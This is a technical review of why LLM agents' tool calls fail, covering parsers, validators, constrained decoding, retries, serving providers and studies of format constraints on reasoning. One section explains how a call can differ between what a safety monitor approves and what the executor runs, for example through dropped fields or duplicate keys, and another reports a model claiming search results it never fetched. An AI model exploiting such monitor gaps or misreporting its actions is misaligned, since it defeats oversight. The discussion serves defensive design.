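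Under any of these settings, the decoder can enforce only what the developer puts in the schema's formal part. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* includes a function for dimming a lamp, with a `brightness` field of type integer. The permitted range, 0 to 100, appears only in the field's description, so a call that sets the brightness to 250 satisfies the schema.

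## How tool calls fail at the parser and the validator

A tool call can fail before the tool runs, because the parser finds no usable call in the model's text or because the validator rejects the call the parser found. The examples below use the email assistant with its closed list of contacts, and add a 60-character limit on `subject`.

| Failure | Example | Does constrained decoding remove it? |
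|---|---|---|
| Text or code fence around the call | "Sure, here it is:" before the JSON, or three backticks before and after it | Yes, if the grammar covers the whole output |
| Malformed JSON | `"body": "Bring the "final" figures"`, with unescaped inner quotation marks | Yes |
| Unknown tool name | `send_mail` instead of `send_email` | Yes, if the grammar covers the name |
| Missing or invented field | No `subject`, or an extra `"urgent": true` | Yes, if the schema requires the one and forbids the other |
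| Forbidden value | `"to": "Dana"` | Yes, apart from capital letters at Anthropic |
| Length or pattern violation | A `subject` of 75 characters | Only if the engine supports the rule |
| Truncation | The output limit falls in the middle of `body` | No |
| Parser misses a good call | The parser expects a slightly different layout | No |

When the model may also write prose, the mask permits text around the call. If an engine enforces the length cap, it allows only the closing quotation mark after character 60, so the subject line may stop in the middle of a word. Anthropic's strict mode does not enforce the cap.

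OpenRouter, which routes requests to many model providers, sorts failures on live traffic in much the same way. Its *Auto Exacto* documentation lists unparseable JSON, a tool name the request did not offer, a missing tool name, and arguments that don't match the schema. A request counts as failed if any of its calls fails. The failure rate excludes truncation caused by the caller's own token limit and calls the parser missed, so it understates how often an agent ends up without a usable call.

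### What a single validity rate hides

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) studied how models fail when the schema appears only in the prompt. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models answered questions in three steps, listing the entities in the question, gathering facts about them and then writing an answer. Each step had its own schema, written for Pydantic, a Python data-validation library. When a reply failed, the model received the error message and up to three more attempts. The replies were structured answers rather than tool calls, but they went through the same kind of parsing and checking.

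Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28.2%) failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the failures, and without it the failure rate was 9.3%.

| Recorded cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence around the JSON | 681 | 60.5% |
| Length limit broken | 263 | 23.4% |
| Pattern broken | 126 | 11.2% |
| Schema returned instead of data | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value outside a fixed list | 8 | 0.7% |
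| Unparseable for another reason | 1 | 0.1% |

Broken JSON had almost disappeared. The one case in the last row was an empty reply from a model that had apparently used up its output limit. Code fences were the main problem, although the prompt told the models not to use them.

Verma's classifier gives each failure one label, and it labels a fenced reply as a fence failure even if the contents have other faults. To find those faults, Verma removed the fences from all 681 fenced replies and validated the contents again. Only 48.0% passed. Of the other 354, 327 broke a length limit, 26 broke a pattern and one lacked a field. The original error messages did not include these faults because the parser had stopped at the fence. A developer who assumed that stripping the fences fixed all 681 replies would be wrong about more than half of them.

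Models with similar failure rates can also need different fixes. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o failed on 13.6%, 15.7% and 16.0% of attempts, respectively. Most of GPT-4o-mini's failures were pattern violations, most of Sonnet's were values over a length limit, and most of GPT-4o's were copies of the schema returned instead of data. Sonnet's failures were partly due to the schema, which capped one field at 250 characters. Eight rejected values for that field were 251 to 315 characters long. When Verma checked Sonnet's same 178 stored replies against higher caps, the failures fell from 28 to 10.

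Recorded fault rates can also mislead when a prompt changes. After examples of good and bad format were added to Haiku's prompt, fenced replies fell from 49.0% to 25.0% of attempts, while recorded length violations rose from 14.4% to 22.7%. When the violations hidden inside fences are included, the length violation rate barely changed, from 37.8% to 36.9%, so the new prompt had mostly exposed faults that were already there.

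The mix of causes depends on the caps and patterns Verma chose. Verma did not test constrained decoding, which would prevent the fences and the copied schemas. It would also prevent the other violations wherever the engine supports the relevant rule.

### Failure rates across models and providers

Published rates vary widely, partly because they count different things. *ToolSpec* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that four fairly small open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families wrote parseable JSON in 93.4% to 100% of cases on two tool-calling benchmarks, a measure of parsing only. In Verma's stricter test, the three GPT-5.6 models failed on 3.5% to 5.3% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 on 4.9%. As of December 2026, OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page reports that the tool-call error rate for a selected group of models fell from 4.1% to 1.1% after the company began sending requests to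 the more reliable providers.

Newer models sometimes make more of these errors than older ones. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, investigated failures in Pi, a program that runs coding agents. Its editing tool takes a list of replacements, each with an `oldText` and a `newText` field. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields of their own, such as `requireUnique` or `matchCase`, which older Claude models did not do. Pi rejected these calls because of the extra fields, although the replacement text was correct in the calls that Ronacher inspected. Opus failed about 20% of the time when it continued one user's long session, but never on a fresh one-line request. Turning on strict mode eliminated the failures. Similarly, in Verma's data, Sonnet 4.6 never fenced its output in 502 attempts, while fences made up most of Sonnet 5's failures.

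The provider matters as well as the model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open Kimi K2 models, sent 4,000 requests to each of several services running the same model in November 2025. The figures in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* are the share of calls that satisfied their schemas, and these are some of them:

| Service | K2 Thinking | K2-0905 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
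| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 86.9% | 100% |
| SGLang | 95.5% | 73.1% |
| vLLM | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Together | 84.6% | 72.0% |
| Chutes | 83.1% | 96.7% |

Chutes did badly on one model and well on the other, while SGLang, an open-source serving program like vLLM, did the reverse. The faults therefore seem to come from how a particular service runs a particular model. The percentages also don't show whether the model should have made a call. With K2 Thinking, Chutes returned calls for 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, while Moonshot's own service returned calls for 1,958.

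When an engineer tried to match Moonshot's results on vLLM, the first run produced 218 valid calls, against nearly 1,300 on the official service, according to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. The engineer found three causes. The serving program had dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. The program also converted empty messages into lists, and the printed form of those lists ended up in the prompt. Finally, the parser required call labels in the form `functions.search:2`. When earlier labels in the conversation led the model to write `search:2` instead, the parser crashed and discarded a good call.

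With the prompt repaired, 1,007 of 1,325 calls were valid. Some of the remaining failures were calls to tools missing from the current request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents these calls with a constrained decoder called the Enforcer. Its 100% score therefore reflects the model and the decoder together, and the model shouldn't be expected to reach it without the decoder.

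In *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026), NVIDIA tried to separate model errors from serving errors in tests of its own serving software, Dynamo. Kimi K2.6 failed 22 of 36 test requests, and NVIDIA traced 21 of the failures to parsing, interfaces or timeouts on the serving side. With a later version of Dynamo, Kimi failed only two, both because it asked for clarification instead of starting the task. The larger gpt-oss model failed 14 of 48 tests with both versions, and NVIDIA attributed 12 of those failures to the model or the engine running it. Most often, the model made one call when the task needed several.

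Changing providers can therefore help as much as changing models. According to OpenRouter's March 2026 announcement of *Auto Exacto*, choosing providers by quality cut tool-call error rates by 88% for the open model GLM-5 and by 80% for GLM-4.7. A measured difference between two agents may also come from their parsers. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends keeping the parsing interface and the rules for repair and retries fixed, or at least equivalent, when comparing models.

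### Why retries help less than the arithmetic suggests

Small failure rates add up over a long task. If each call fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ calls is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 50$, the chance that at least one call fails is $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.395$, or about 40%. If the agent retries each failed call once, and the retry is independent of the first attempt, both attempts fail with probability $p^2 = 0.0001$. The chance that at least one of the 50 calls fails both times is then $1 - 0.9999^{50} \approx 0.005$, or about 0.5%.

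Real retries start from nearly the same context, so whatever caused the first failure is usually still there. Let $c$ be the probability that a retry fails given that the first attempt failed. The chance that at least one call in the task fails both attempts is then $1 - (1 - pc)^n$. With $c = 0.5$, this is 22%, more than forty times the figure for independent retries.

A value near 0.5 is realistic for at least one model. In Verma's study, all 475 of Haiku's first attempts failed, and so did 235 of its second attempts. Dependence between attempts can also help the agent. If Haiku's retries had been independent and had failed at the initial rate of 100%, none would have succeeded. Verma didn't test retries without the error message, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the message.

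In 24 cases Haiku used up all four attempts, and the same field exceeded its length cap on every attempt. The early error messages reported only that the fenced text was not JSON. In 23 of the 24 cases, Haiku received just one message that mentioned the length problem, before its last attempt. Across the whole study, 32.2% of retry messages reported a parsing error and omitted a schema violation that was already present. Verma suggests removing the fence before writing the error message, but did not test whether that would help.

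Even an accurate error message may not lead the model to correct its call. In one of OpenRouter's simulated airline bookings, GPT-4o-mini split a payment into amounts that did not add up to the ticket price. The model repeated the identical call dozens of times, and the booking tool rejected it with the same explanation each time, until the run reached its limit of 200 steps.

Failures also cluster by session, as they did in Ronacher's case. Suppose that 5% of sessions have a failure rate of 20% per call and the rest have none. The average is still 1%, but only about 5% of 50-call sessions contain a failure, compared with 40% if every call had a 1% failure rate. Retrying each failed call once does little for the affected sessions. Even if the retries fail independently, 87% of those sessions still end up with a broken call. That is 4.4% of all sessions, compared with 0.5% if failures were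 spread evenly. A developer who knows only the average can't tell whether failures are clustered or evenly spread.

### When the monitor and the executor read different calls

Developers can also keep the agent working by repairing a bad call in software, without asking the model again. Ronacher examined Claude Code's client code and found that it accepts alternative field names, converts types, fixes broken Unicode and drops unknown fields, mostly without any notice. Ronacher suspects that this tolerance also explains the invented fields. If Anthropic trains its models in a similarly tolerant environment and rewards finished tasks, a slightly malformed call doesn't reduce the model's reward. Only the newer models showed the fault, which fits this explanation, but Anthropic doesn't publish its training environment, so the idea remains a hypothesis.

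Repairing a call after a monitor has checked it creates a problem for oversight, because the call that runs may differ from the one the monitor approved. Suppose the email assistant writes a call with the field `"draft_only": true`, which the tool does not have. A monitor reading the model's text reasonably takes this as a request to save a draft and approves it. The executor then drops the unknown field and sends the email.

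Duplicate fields allow the same mismatch. If a call contains `to` twice, once with Dana Reyes's address and once with a stranger's, many JSON parsers keep the last value, while others keep the first or report an error. If the monitor keeps the first and the executor keeps the last, the monitor checks one address and the executor sends the mail to the other. An attacker who can influence the text of a call could exploit this difference.

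NVIDIA's tests show that parsers alter arguments even without an attacker. In some tests, an argument contained text that resembled the markers around a tool call. With the model Gemma 4, the parser cut a database command short before that text. If a command was meant to delete certain rows, a cut at the wrong point could remove the condition and leave an instruction to delete every row. A monitor that read the model's original output would still see the condition.

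Validators also differ in which calls they accept. OpenRouter checks calls against Draft 7, an older version of JSON Schema, so it ignores rules that only newer versions define. It also uses JavaScript's rules for text patterns, which partly differ from those of the JSON Schema standard, and it counts every call to a tool without a usable schema as valid. These choices are sensible for collecting statistics, but a monitor shouldn't be designed on the assumption that "valid" means the same thing in every component.

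It is safest to parse and repair the call once, then give the resulting object to both the monitor and the executor. The log should include the model's original text and each repair. Removing a code fence carries little risk because it doesn't change the arguments. But dropping a field or guessing a value can change the action, so in those cases it is usually better to reject the call. Constrained decoding reduces the number of calls that need repair, but it doesn't prevent a parser from cutting an argument short.

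### When an output schema blocks the tool call

Sometimes the constraint itself causes the failure. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes a working agent that analyses enquiries from foreign buyers. The agent was supposed to search the web and a knowledge base, then return its analysis as JSON with fields for the buyer's background, the product, recommendations and key findings. When the developers enforced that output schema, the agent stopped searching.

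The researchers tested seven models under three conditions: tools only, an output schema only, and both. With tools only, all seven models called tools in 100% of sessions. With both, the six open models fell to 0%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini stayed at 100%. The open models still produced answers that looked complete and would have passed a format check. One filled in the buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results", although it had not run a search.

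Each condition had only five runs per model, all using the same enquiry about LED strip lights. This is weak evidence about any single model, since a model that called tools in 45% of sessions would still have a 5% chance of calling none in five. But Li and colleagues also ran more than 200 varied queries on one Qwen model, and it made no calls in any of them.

The stronger evidence is the mechanism, which the paper traces through SGLang's code. SGLang turns the output schema into a mask over the entire reply. A Qwen tool call begins with a tag that opens with an angle bracket, but the mask requires the reply to begin with a brace, so the model can't start a call no matter how much probability it gives to one. The paper's claim that valid JSON never permits an angle bracket is too strong, because JSON allows one inside a string, but by the time the model can write one there, it is already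 writing its final answer.

Li and colleagues also propose a behavioural hypothesis, "Constraint Priority Inversion", in which models faced with both demands prioritise satisfying the schema over taking action. Their results give little reason to believe it, because the mask would remove the calls whatever the model's priorities. The mask also explains why the calls did not return when the researchers made tool use mandatory or fine-tuned the model on up to 6,000 examples. Some answers contained `"need_search": true` without any search, which the paper treats as a sign of a model-level effect, but a model that tried to search and was blocked by the mask would write the same thing.

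The researchers also argue that the cause is probably in the models because the calls vanished under both SGLang and vLLM. But the paper's appendix lists XGrammar as the constraint engine for both, so the two systems shared the component that may be responsible. A better test, which the researchers did not run, would put the schema in the prompt without enforcing it. If the calls came back, the mask would be the whole explanation. If they did not, the researchers' hypothesis would have some support. The researchers also inspected the mask only for Qwen's call format, so the same mechanism is likely in the other model families but was not observed there.

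GPT-5.4-mini may have avoided the conflict because OpenAI's service allows either a call or a final answer, though the paper can't confirm this from outside. The conflict can affect closed models too. In *generateText with Output.object() + tools*, GitHub user egorprnn reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 returned the arguments of a call as ordinary text, without a structured call. The client library had added the output schema to every step of the loop, even when the model needed a tool. This is one user's bug report, and the fault is milder, since the models at least tried to make the call.

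Li and colleagues fixed their agent by running the model twice. In the first pass, the model has tools but no output schema, and in the second it has the schema and the collected results but no tools. The agent again used tools in 100% of sessions, with five to eight calls in each, and every final answer still matched the schema. This method requires an extra run of the model over a longer prompt. It also prevents the model from looking up any information that turns out to be missing when it fills in the fields. Engines such as XGrammar-2 can express a grammar that avoids this second problem by accepting either a tool call or a final answer at each step.

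## Whether constraints improve the choice of action

Enforcing a schema could make an agent's choices better or worse. It might remove a class of errors, such as calls to tools that don't exist, and so let the agent finish more tasks. Or it might impair the model's reasoning, because the model has to solve the problem and satisfy the schema in the same text. Both effects can occur at once. Researchers have argued about their relative size since 2024, but many of their experiments changed the prompt or the task along with the format, which makes the results hard to compare.

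### The dispute over format and reasoning

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared free natural-language answers with answers produced using JSON mode, format instructions in the prompt, or a two-step method in which the model answers freely and then converts its answer to the required format. Strict formats tended to lower accuracy on multi-step reasoning problems, while the two-step method scored almost the same as free answers. Strict formats could help with classification. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode on DDXPlus, a set of medical diagnosis problems, and Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers reduced errors in choosing one.

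Choosing a tool from a list is a kind of classification, while working out its arguments may take reasoning. The 2024 results therefore don't predict one overall effect of constraints on tool calls.

Dottxt, the company behind Outlines, objected the same year in a post called *Say What You Mean* that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained answers was unfair. *CRANE* (2025), by Debangshu Banerjee and colleagues, then offered a theoretical reason for the loss. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it has to write out intermediate results to solve long problems. The paper proves that if a grammar permits only a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning before them, the model can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that constant-depth circuits can handle. An agent that must reply at once with one of ten tool names is under this kind of constraint.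 *CRANE* proposes letting the model reason freely and constraining only the answer.

Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested eleven open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using Outlines to enforce JSON. They report that constraints often help base models, which are trained only to predict text, and often harm instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. Their results on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, support only the second claim. All six instruction-tuned models lost accuracy under constraints, but only two of the five base models gained. The base version of Llama 3 rose from 42.5% to 59.6%, for example, while the base version of OLMo fell from 72.0% to 38.0%.

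These losses are also hard to attribute to the decoder. Schall and de Melo chose the best prompt separately for each combination of model, task and decoding method, so the constrained and unconstrained conditions could have had different prompts. They counted a SQuAD answer as correct if it contained the right words anywhere, which favours unconstrained answers because they tend to be longer. On MMLU, which is closer to tool selection because it is multiple-choice, nine of the eleven models scored within five points of their unconstrained result. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 was one of the two exceptions, falling from 54.4% to 41.0%.

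In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effects of the prompt and the decoder separately by running the same prompt with and without the decoder enforcing the format. On mathematics, science and logic problems, asking six open models for a structured answer lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the structure lowered it by another 1.6. The effect was significant in 39 combinations of model, task and format. The loss was already present with the prompt alone in 36 of these, and came from enforcement alone in only three. When the models answered freely and then reformatted the answer in a second call, they recovered most of the lost accuracy.

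Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, also blame the prompt, but they found that enforcing the format helped. They tested open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and letter puzzles, and constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding when the prompt and format were the same. In one comparison, a second model extracted the answer from the same finished reasoning with and without constraints. Constraining the extraction raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% on the smallest model's reasoning and from 86.8% to 89.9% on a 9-billion-parameter model's reasoning.

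Much of the disagreement between the two papers probably comes from how they score answers. *The Format Tax* aimed to measure reasoning alone, so when an output did not parse, the software searched the text for the answer. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% in that study, but validity did not count toward the score. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer that software cannot extract as wrong. Their rule is closer to an agent's situation, because a call that the parser can't find doesn't run, though an agent can usually try again.

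Nguyen and colleagues found that the benefit also depended on the kind of constraint. Enforcing the JSON layout helped little when a model already followed it. Rules about the answer itself, such as requiring exactly four letters when a puzzle has four words, helped more, with gains of up to 17.4%. In a tool call, a list of permitted recipients or a numeric range is the same kind of rule. The researchers also forced some models to begin with "Let's think step by step", which usually helped but lowered one model's score by 6.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

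### What the invalid calls turn into

Nguyen and colleagues support their results with a short proof. Fix the prompt and any reasoning that comes before the answer, and let $y$ be an answer that the schema permits. If $p(y)$ is its probability without constraints, multiplying the masked probabilities over all steps gives its probability with them:

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge p(y)$$

The inequality holds because each $Z_t$, the share of probability on the tokens the mask allows, is at most 1. So if the schema permits the correct answer, the mask can't make that answer less likely.

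The proof assumes that the schema allows the correct answer, but for agents it sometimes doesn't. The output schema in Li and colleagues' trade-enquiry agent did not permit tool calls, so it ruled out the right action.

The inequality also holds for every wrong answer that the schema permits. Masking moves the probability of invalid calls onto valid ones, and the proof doesn't determine which valid ones receive it. Suppose the email assistant, asked to write to Dana Reyes a hundred times, produces 25 invalid calls, most of them addressed simply to "Dana". These two outcomes are both consistent with the proof:

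| | To Dana Reyes | To Dana Cole | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| Mask, good case | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Mask, bad case | 75 | 25 | 0 |

Even in the bad case, accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, but the client receives five times as many internal emails. Without the mask, a validator would have stopped the 25 invalid calls and returned an error, and the agent would have had to retry. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure for an agent whose mistakes are hard to undo, and a useful experiment has to count calls that are valid but wrong separately.

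Ronacher's coding agent was close to the good case, because the rejected edits that Ronacher inspected were correct except for an extra field. The deletion request with a made-up message ID is closer to the bad case.

### Tool selection in plain language

Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, report the largest advantage for unstructured calls. They were building on Tam and colleagues, and cite a loss of 27.3 points on school mathematics problems when a model had to answer in JSON. In their system, a separate model call reads the user's message, thinks briefly and marks every available tool with yes or no. A simple parser then runs the tools marked yes. For a customer asking about an old order, the output might be:

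```
Thinking: The customer wants the receipt for an earlier order.
Website Information – NO
Talk to a Human – NO
Past Purchases – YES
Assessment finished.
```

Johnson and colleagues compared the yes-or-no list with native tool calling on ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The 6,400 trials covered two settings, customer service for a music venue and a mental health assistant. A trial counted as correct only if the model selected exactly the right set of tools. Average accuracy was 69.1% with native calls and 87.5% with the list. All ten models improved with the list. GPT-5 gained 6.2 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.2, and Kimi K2 more than 50.

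The new method differs from native calling in several ways besides the format. Its prompt tells the model to think before it answers, while the native condition had no matching instruction. The list also makes the model consider each tool, which matters because 14 of the 32 user messages needed several tools at once. A model that calls one tool and waits for the result before calling the next would finish the job over several turns, but it fails in a single-turn test.

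The serving software may have contributed too. The open models, which Johnson and colleagues accessed through Together AI, gained 26.1 points on average, compared with 10.6 for the closed models. Together also returned many invalid calls when Moonshot tested it with a later version of Kimi K2. A yes-or-no list bypasses the native call parser, so if the parser was losing calls, part of Kimi's 50-point gain came from avoiding those losses.

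None of the tools took arguments. For the email assistant, "send email: YES" leaves out the recipient and the message, and schemas are most useful for specifying such arguments. The 6,400 trials used only 32 different messages, repeated across models, prompts and runs. When another model reworded the prompts, the advantage fell from 21.2 points to 15.4, so some of it depended on the wording.

The yes-or-no list is itself quite a rigid format. A developer could express it as a JSON object with a text field for the thinking, followed by one true-or-false field for each tool:

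```json
{
  "thinking": "The customer wants the receipt for an earlier order.",
  "website_information": false,
  "talk_to_a_human": false,
  "past_purchases": true
}
```

Johnson and colleagues did not test this version. If it scored as well as the plain-language list, the gain over native calling would come from the separate decision on each tool and the thinking before it. If it scored as badly as native calling, JSON would be the more likely cause of the lower accuracy. The study is good evidence that native tool calling was not the best way to select tools in 2025. It doesn't show that enforcing a schema lowers accuracy, because Johnson and colleagues did not vary enforcement.

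### Declining to call a tool

Sometimes the right action is to call no tool. If a user asks an email assistant to book a flight and it has no tool for that, it should say so. A constraint that permits only the names of real tools prevents this response, and even a constraint with a "none" option may make it less likely.

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Jonggeun Lee, Song et al., 2025) tested four small models on two benchmarks. RoTBench tests whether a model can choose the right tool from many, and part of MetaTool tests whether it recognises that no available tool is suitable. Without constraints, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right tool in 49.5% of RoTBench's single-turn cases. Qwen2.5-3B correctly declined in 83.6% of the MetaTool cases. Limiting the output to a fixed list improved tool selection but reduced accuracy on requests for which no tool was suitable.

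The paper's own method renames the tools and leaves the decoder unchanged. The model reads a tool's description and suggests 32 names for it. Software then picks the name that is similar in spelling to the largest number of the others. The rationale is that a model repeats itself when a naming pattern is familiar from training. Renaming cut the number of invented tool names by 80% and improved both tool selection and declining in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49.5% to 55.2% on tool selection and from 78.3% to 88.2% on declining. A developer can therefore prevent many invalid names by renaming tools, without the trade-off that enforcement brought.

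Janghoon Lee examined that trade-off more closely in *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026). Lee tested three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 200 user requests from MetaTool in English and Korean. Each request was presented once with the right tool among the ten on offer and once with ten tools that didn't fit. The prompt told the model to answer "None" if no tool fitted.

Each model received the same prompt under three conditions. In the first, it could write up to 256 tokens freely. In the second, it wrote freely but stopped at the end of the first line. In the third, it also stopped there, and a mask allowed only the ten names and "None". A grammar also determines where an answer ends, so comparing only the first and third conditions would attribute any effect of the early stop to the mask. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

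| Model and language | Declining: mask alone | Declining: mask and stop | Right tool: mask alone | Right tool: mask and stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −23.5 | −29.5 | +26.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | +19.5 | −0.5 | +32.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | −24.0 | −26.5 | +11.0 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −13.0 | −24.5 | +10.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | −8.8 | −8.8 | +5.9 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | +2.0 | +1.5 | +13.5 | +62.7 |

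The mask improved the choice of tool in all six cases, but in four of them it made the model worse at declining to call a tool when none fitted. The smallest model did worst at this. With the mask on, it named an unsuitable tool for 64.5% of the English requests that no tool fitted.

The mask can turn a correct "None" into a wrong answer even though "None" is on its list. Lee ran the models without sampling randomness, so the mask could change an answer only by forbidding the token that the model ranked first. Most of the lost refusals were therefore probably worded differently from the listed "None". For example, Lee's scoring accepts "The answer is None", but the mask forbids the word "The". The most likely token still allowed may then be the start of a tool's name. An exploratory analysis fits this explanation. The share of first-token probability on forbidden tokens did not predict the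 damage until it reached about 48%, and above that point the damage rose steeply.

In English, the 4B model's choice of tool improved by 59.6 points between the free and masked conditions, but the early stop alone accounts for 53.7 of them. Lee's scoring rule is likely a reason for much of the gain. It marks any answer that names two tools as wrong, so a long answer that discusses the alternatives fails even if it settles on the right one. For the smallest model in Korean, the early stop lowered the score on declining by 20.0 points and the mask raised it by 19.5, so comparing only the free and masked conditions would have shown almost no effect.

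Lee concludes that the mask repairs unreadable answers but doesn't change the models' judgement. Of the 698 wrong responses that the mask turned into correct refusals, 545 had contained no readable answer. Lee tested only small models with a single constraint engine, and the models chose a tool name without filling in any arguments. Even so, a developer who restricts an agent to a list of tools should test it on requests that none of them fit, because a benchmark on which some tool is always right will show only the improvement.

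### Reasoning before a forced choice

CRANE's remedy of reasoning first and constraining afterwards can also be applied to tool calls. *Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) tested a similar method with the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark. Each task offers two to four functions, one of which is correct. The model wrote a set number of reasoning tokens and then a JSON call. In the constrained version, software calculated how probable each candidate function's name was as a continuation, inserted the most probable one, and let the model write the arguments freely.

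| Reasoning tokens | 1.5B, free | 1.5B, name forced | 7B, free | 7B, name forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 47.5% | 40.5% | 58.5% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 62.5% | 82.5% | 63.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 58.0% | 18.0% | 33.5% |

Requiring a valid function name prevented models from inventing functions, but without reasoning they still often chose the wrong one. The smaller model picked a wrong candidate in 24.5% of tasks with the constraint and 30.5% without it. Allowing 32 tokens of free reasoning, with no constraint, reduced this error far more, to 1.5%.

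At 32 tokens, forcing the function name lowered the 7B model's score by 19 points. The forced function was always right, so all of these failures were in the arguments. Qi attributes them to inserting the name as fixed text instead of letting the model generate it. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model's next prediction depends on the preceding tokens and not on where they came from. The inserted text must have differed from what the model would have written, perhaps in the field name or in how the string was split into tokens. Some of the argument text was malformed, and some of it began an imaginary new question. A decoder that enforced the whole schema would have blocked much of this, so the 19-point loss is weak evidence about vendors' strict modes.

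Another possible explanation for the fall in accuracy at 256 tokens is that the Qwen models finished the question early and ran on into another one. They always used up their whole reasoning allowance, and in one unconstrained run a question about the weather ended in a call to `photosynthesis.process`. Qi argues instead that long reasoning misdirects the model towards wrong or invented functions, but recorded no wrong choices for either model when software compared the candidates after 256 tokens of reasoning. A constraint would help if the models were running on into other questions, and the smaller model's recovery from 25.0% to 58.0% suggests that it did.

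Qi's preferred method needs no constraint. The prompt ends with the word "Function:", so the model first names a function, then lists the main arguments and writes the call. This method scored 64.0% and 83.0% on the two models, with no invented function names. Sixteen tokens of free reasoning scored higher, at 71.5% and 84.5%.

Constraints matter more when sampling is more random, because the model then picks unlikely tokens more often. Dang and Ermon measured this on the same leaderboard with Dream, a diffusion language model. Without constraints, its accuracy on one set of JSON calls fell from 63.9% when it always took the most probable token to 22.3% when it sampled at random. With their constraint, accuracy under random sampling stayed close to accuracy when taking the most probable token. Their decoder also changes the order in which the model fills in tokens, and they attribute part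 of the gain to that.

### Schemas as descriptions

A schema can also affect an agent's choices as text in the prompt. Sigdel and Baral tested this with their paired prose and JSON Schema descriptions, and a third condition added detailed error messages to the schema. The agent had to diagnose software faults from logs, metrics, configuration files and code in at most 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps.

The agent made an average of 5.39 invalid calls per run with prose descriptions and 3.72 with schemas. Valid but unproductive calls rose from an average of 0.93 per run to 3.03. The detailed error messages made no difference to either average.

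The pilot had only eight tasks, and the agent solved none of them under any condition. It ran on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, far smaller than developers would normally choose for this work. When a model can't do the tasks, almost any call that becomes valid will still be unproductive, so the increase in unproductive calls may be little more than a change in how failed calls are classified. A capable model might have turned the same reduction in invalid calls into finished tasks. The pilot does show why a falling error rate is weak evidence of a better agent, since invalid calls fell by 31% and the agent still finished no tasks.

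### Which comparisons isolate enforcement

To isolate the effect of enforcement, an experiment must change only the decoder and keep the model, prompt and tool descriptions the same. Few of these studies do that for tool calls.

| Comparison | What changed | What the model had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schall and de Melo | Enforcement, and possibly the prompt | Answers to questions |
| *The Format Tax*, same-prompt test | Enforcement only | Reasoning and an answer |
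| Nguyen and colleagues | Enforcement only | Reasoning and an answer |
| Johnson and colleagues | Format, prompt, reasoning and number of model calls | Tool names, no arguments |
| Janghoon Lee, mask alone | Enforcement only | One tool name or "None" |
| Qi | Inserted function name | A full call with free arguments |
| Dang and Ermon | Enforcement and the order of decoding | A full call |
| Sigdel and Baral | Description and error messages | Calls over several steps |

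Lee's experiment is the cleanest test of tool choice, but it covers only tool names. None of these experiments isolates the effect of enforcement on an ordinary language model that writes complete calls over a long task, which is the case that matters most for agents. Differences in training also make the results harder to interpret. Schall and de Melo's base and instruction-tuned models reacted differently to the same kind of constraint, and a model trained on its vendor's own call format makes fewer errors for the mask to correct.

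The results for newer commercial models are more favourable to structured output. In *The Format Tax*, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. Enforcing JSON changed little for Haiku and GPT-5.4-nano, and Grok scored 7.6 points higher on logic puzzles than when it answered freely. These are small or fast models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger ones. *The Format Tax* also warns against applying its results to function calling. Still, the results suggest that structured output need not reduce a model's ability to reason.

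The effect of enforcing a format can also depend heavily on the grammar. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 2.7 points when the prompt asked for XML, a format that wraps each item in tags, and by 59.4 points when the decoder enforced it. The model wrote much shorter outputs, some of them placeholders for calculations it did not do. With the same XML prompt and enforcement, it scored 29.5%, while the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7%. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model for enforced JSON and that the training did not carry over to other grammars. An agent whose developer writes a custom grammar for its tool inputs could have the same problem even if every call is valid.

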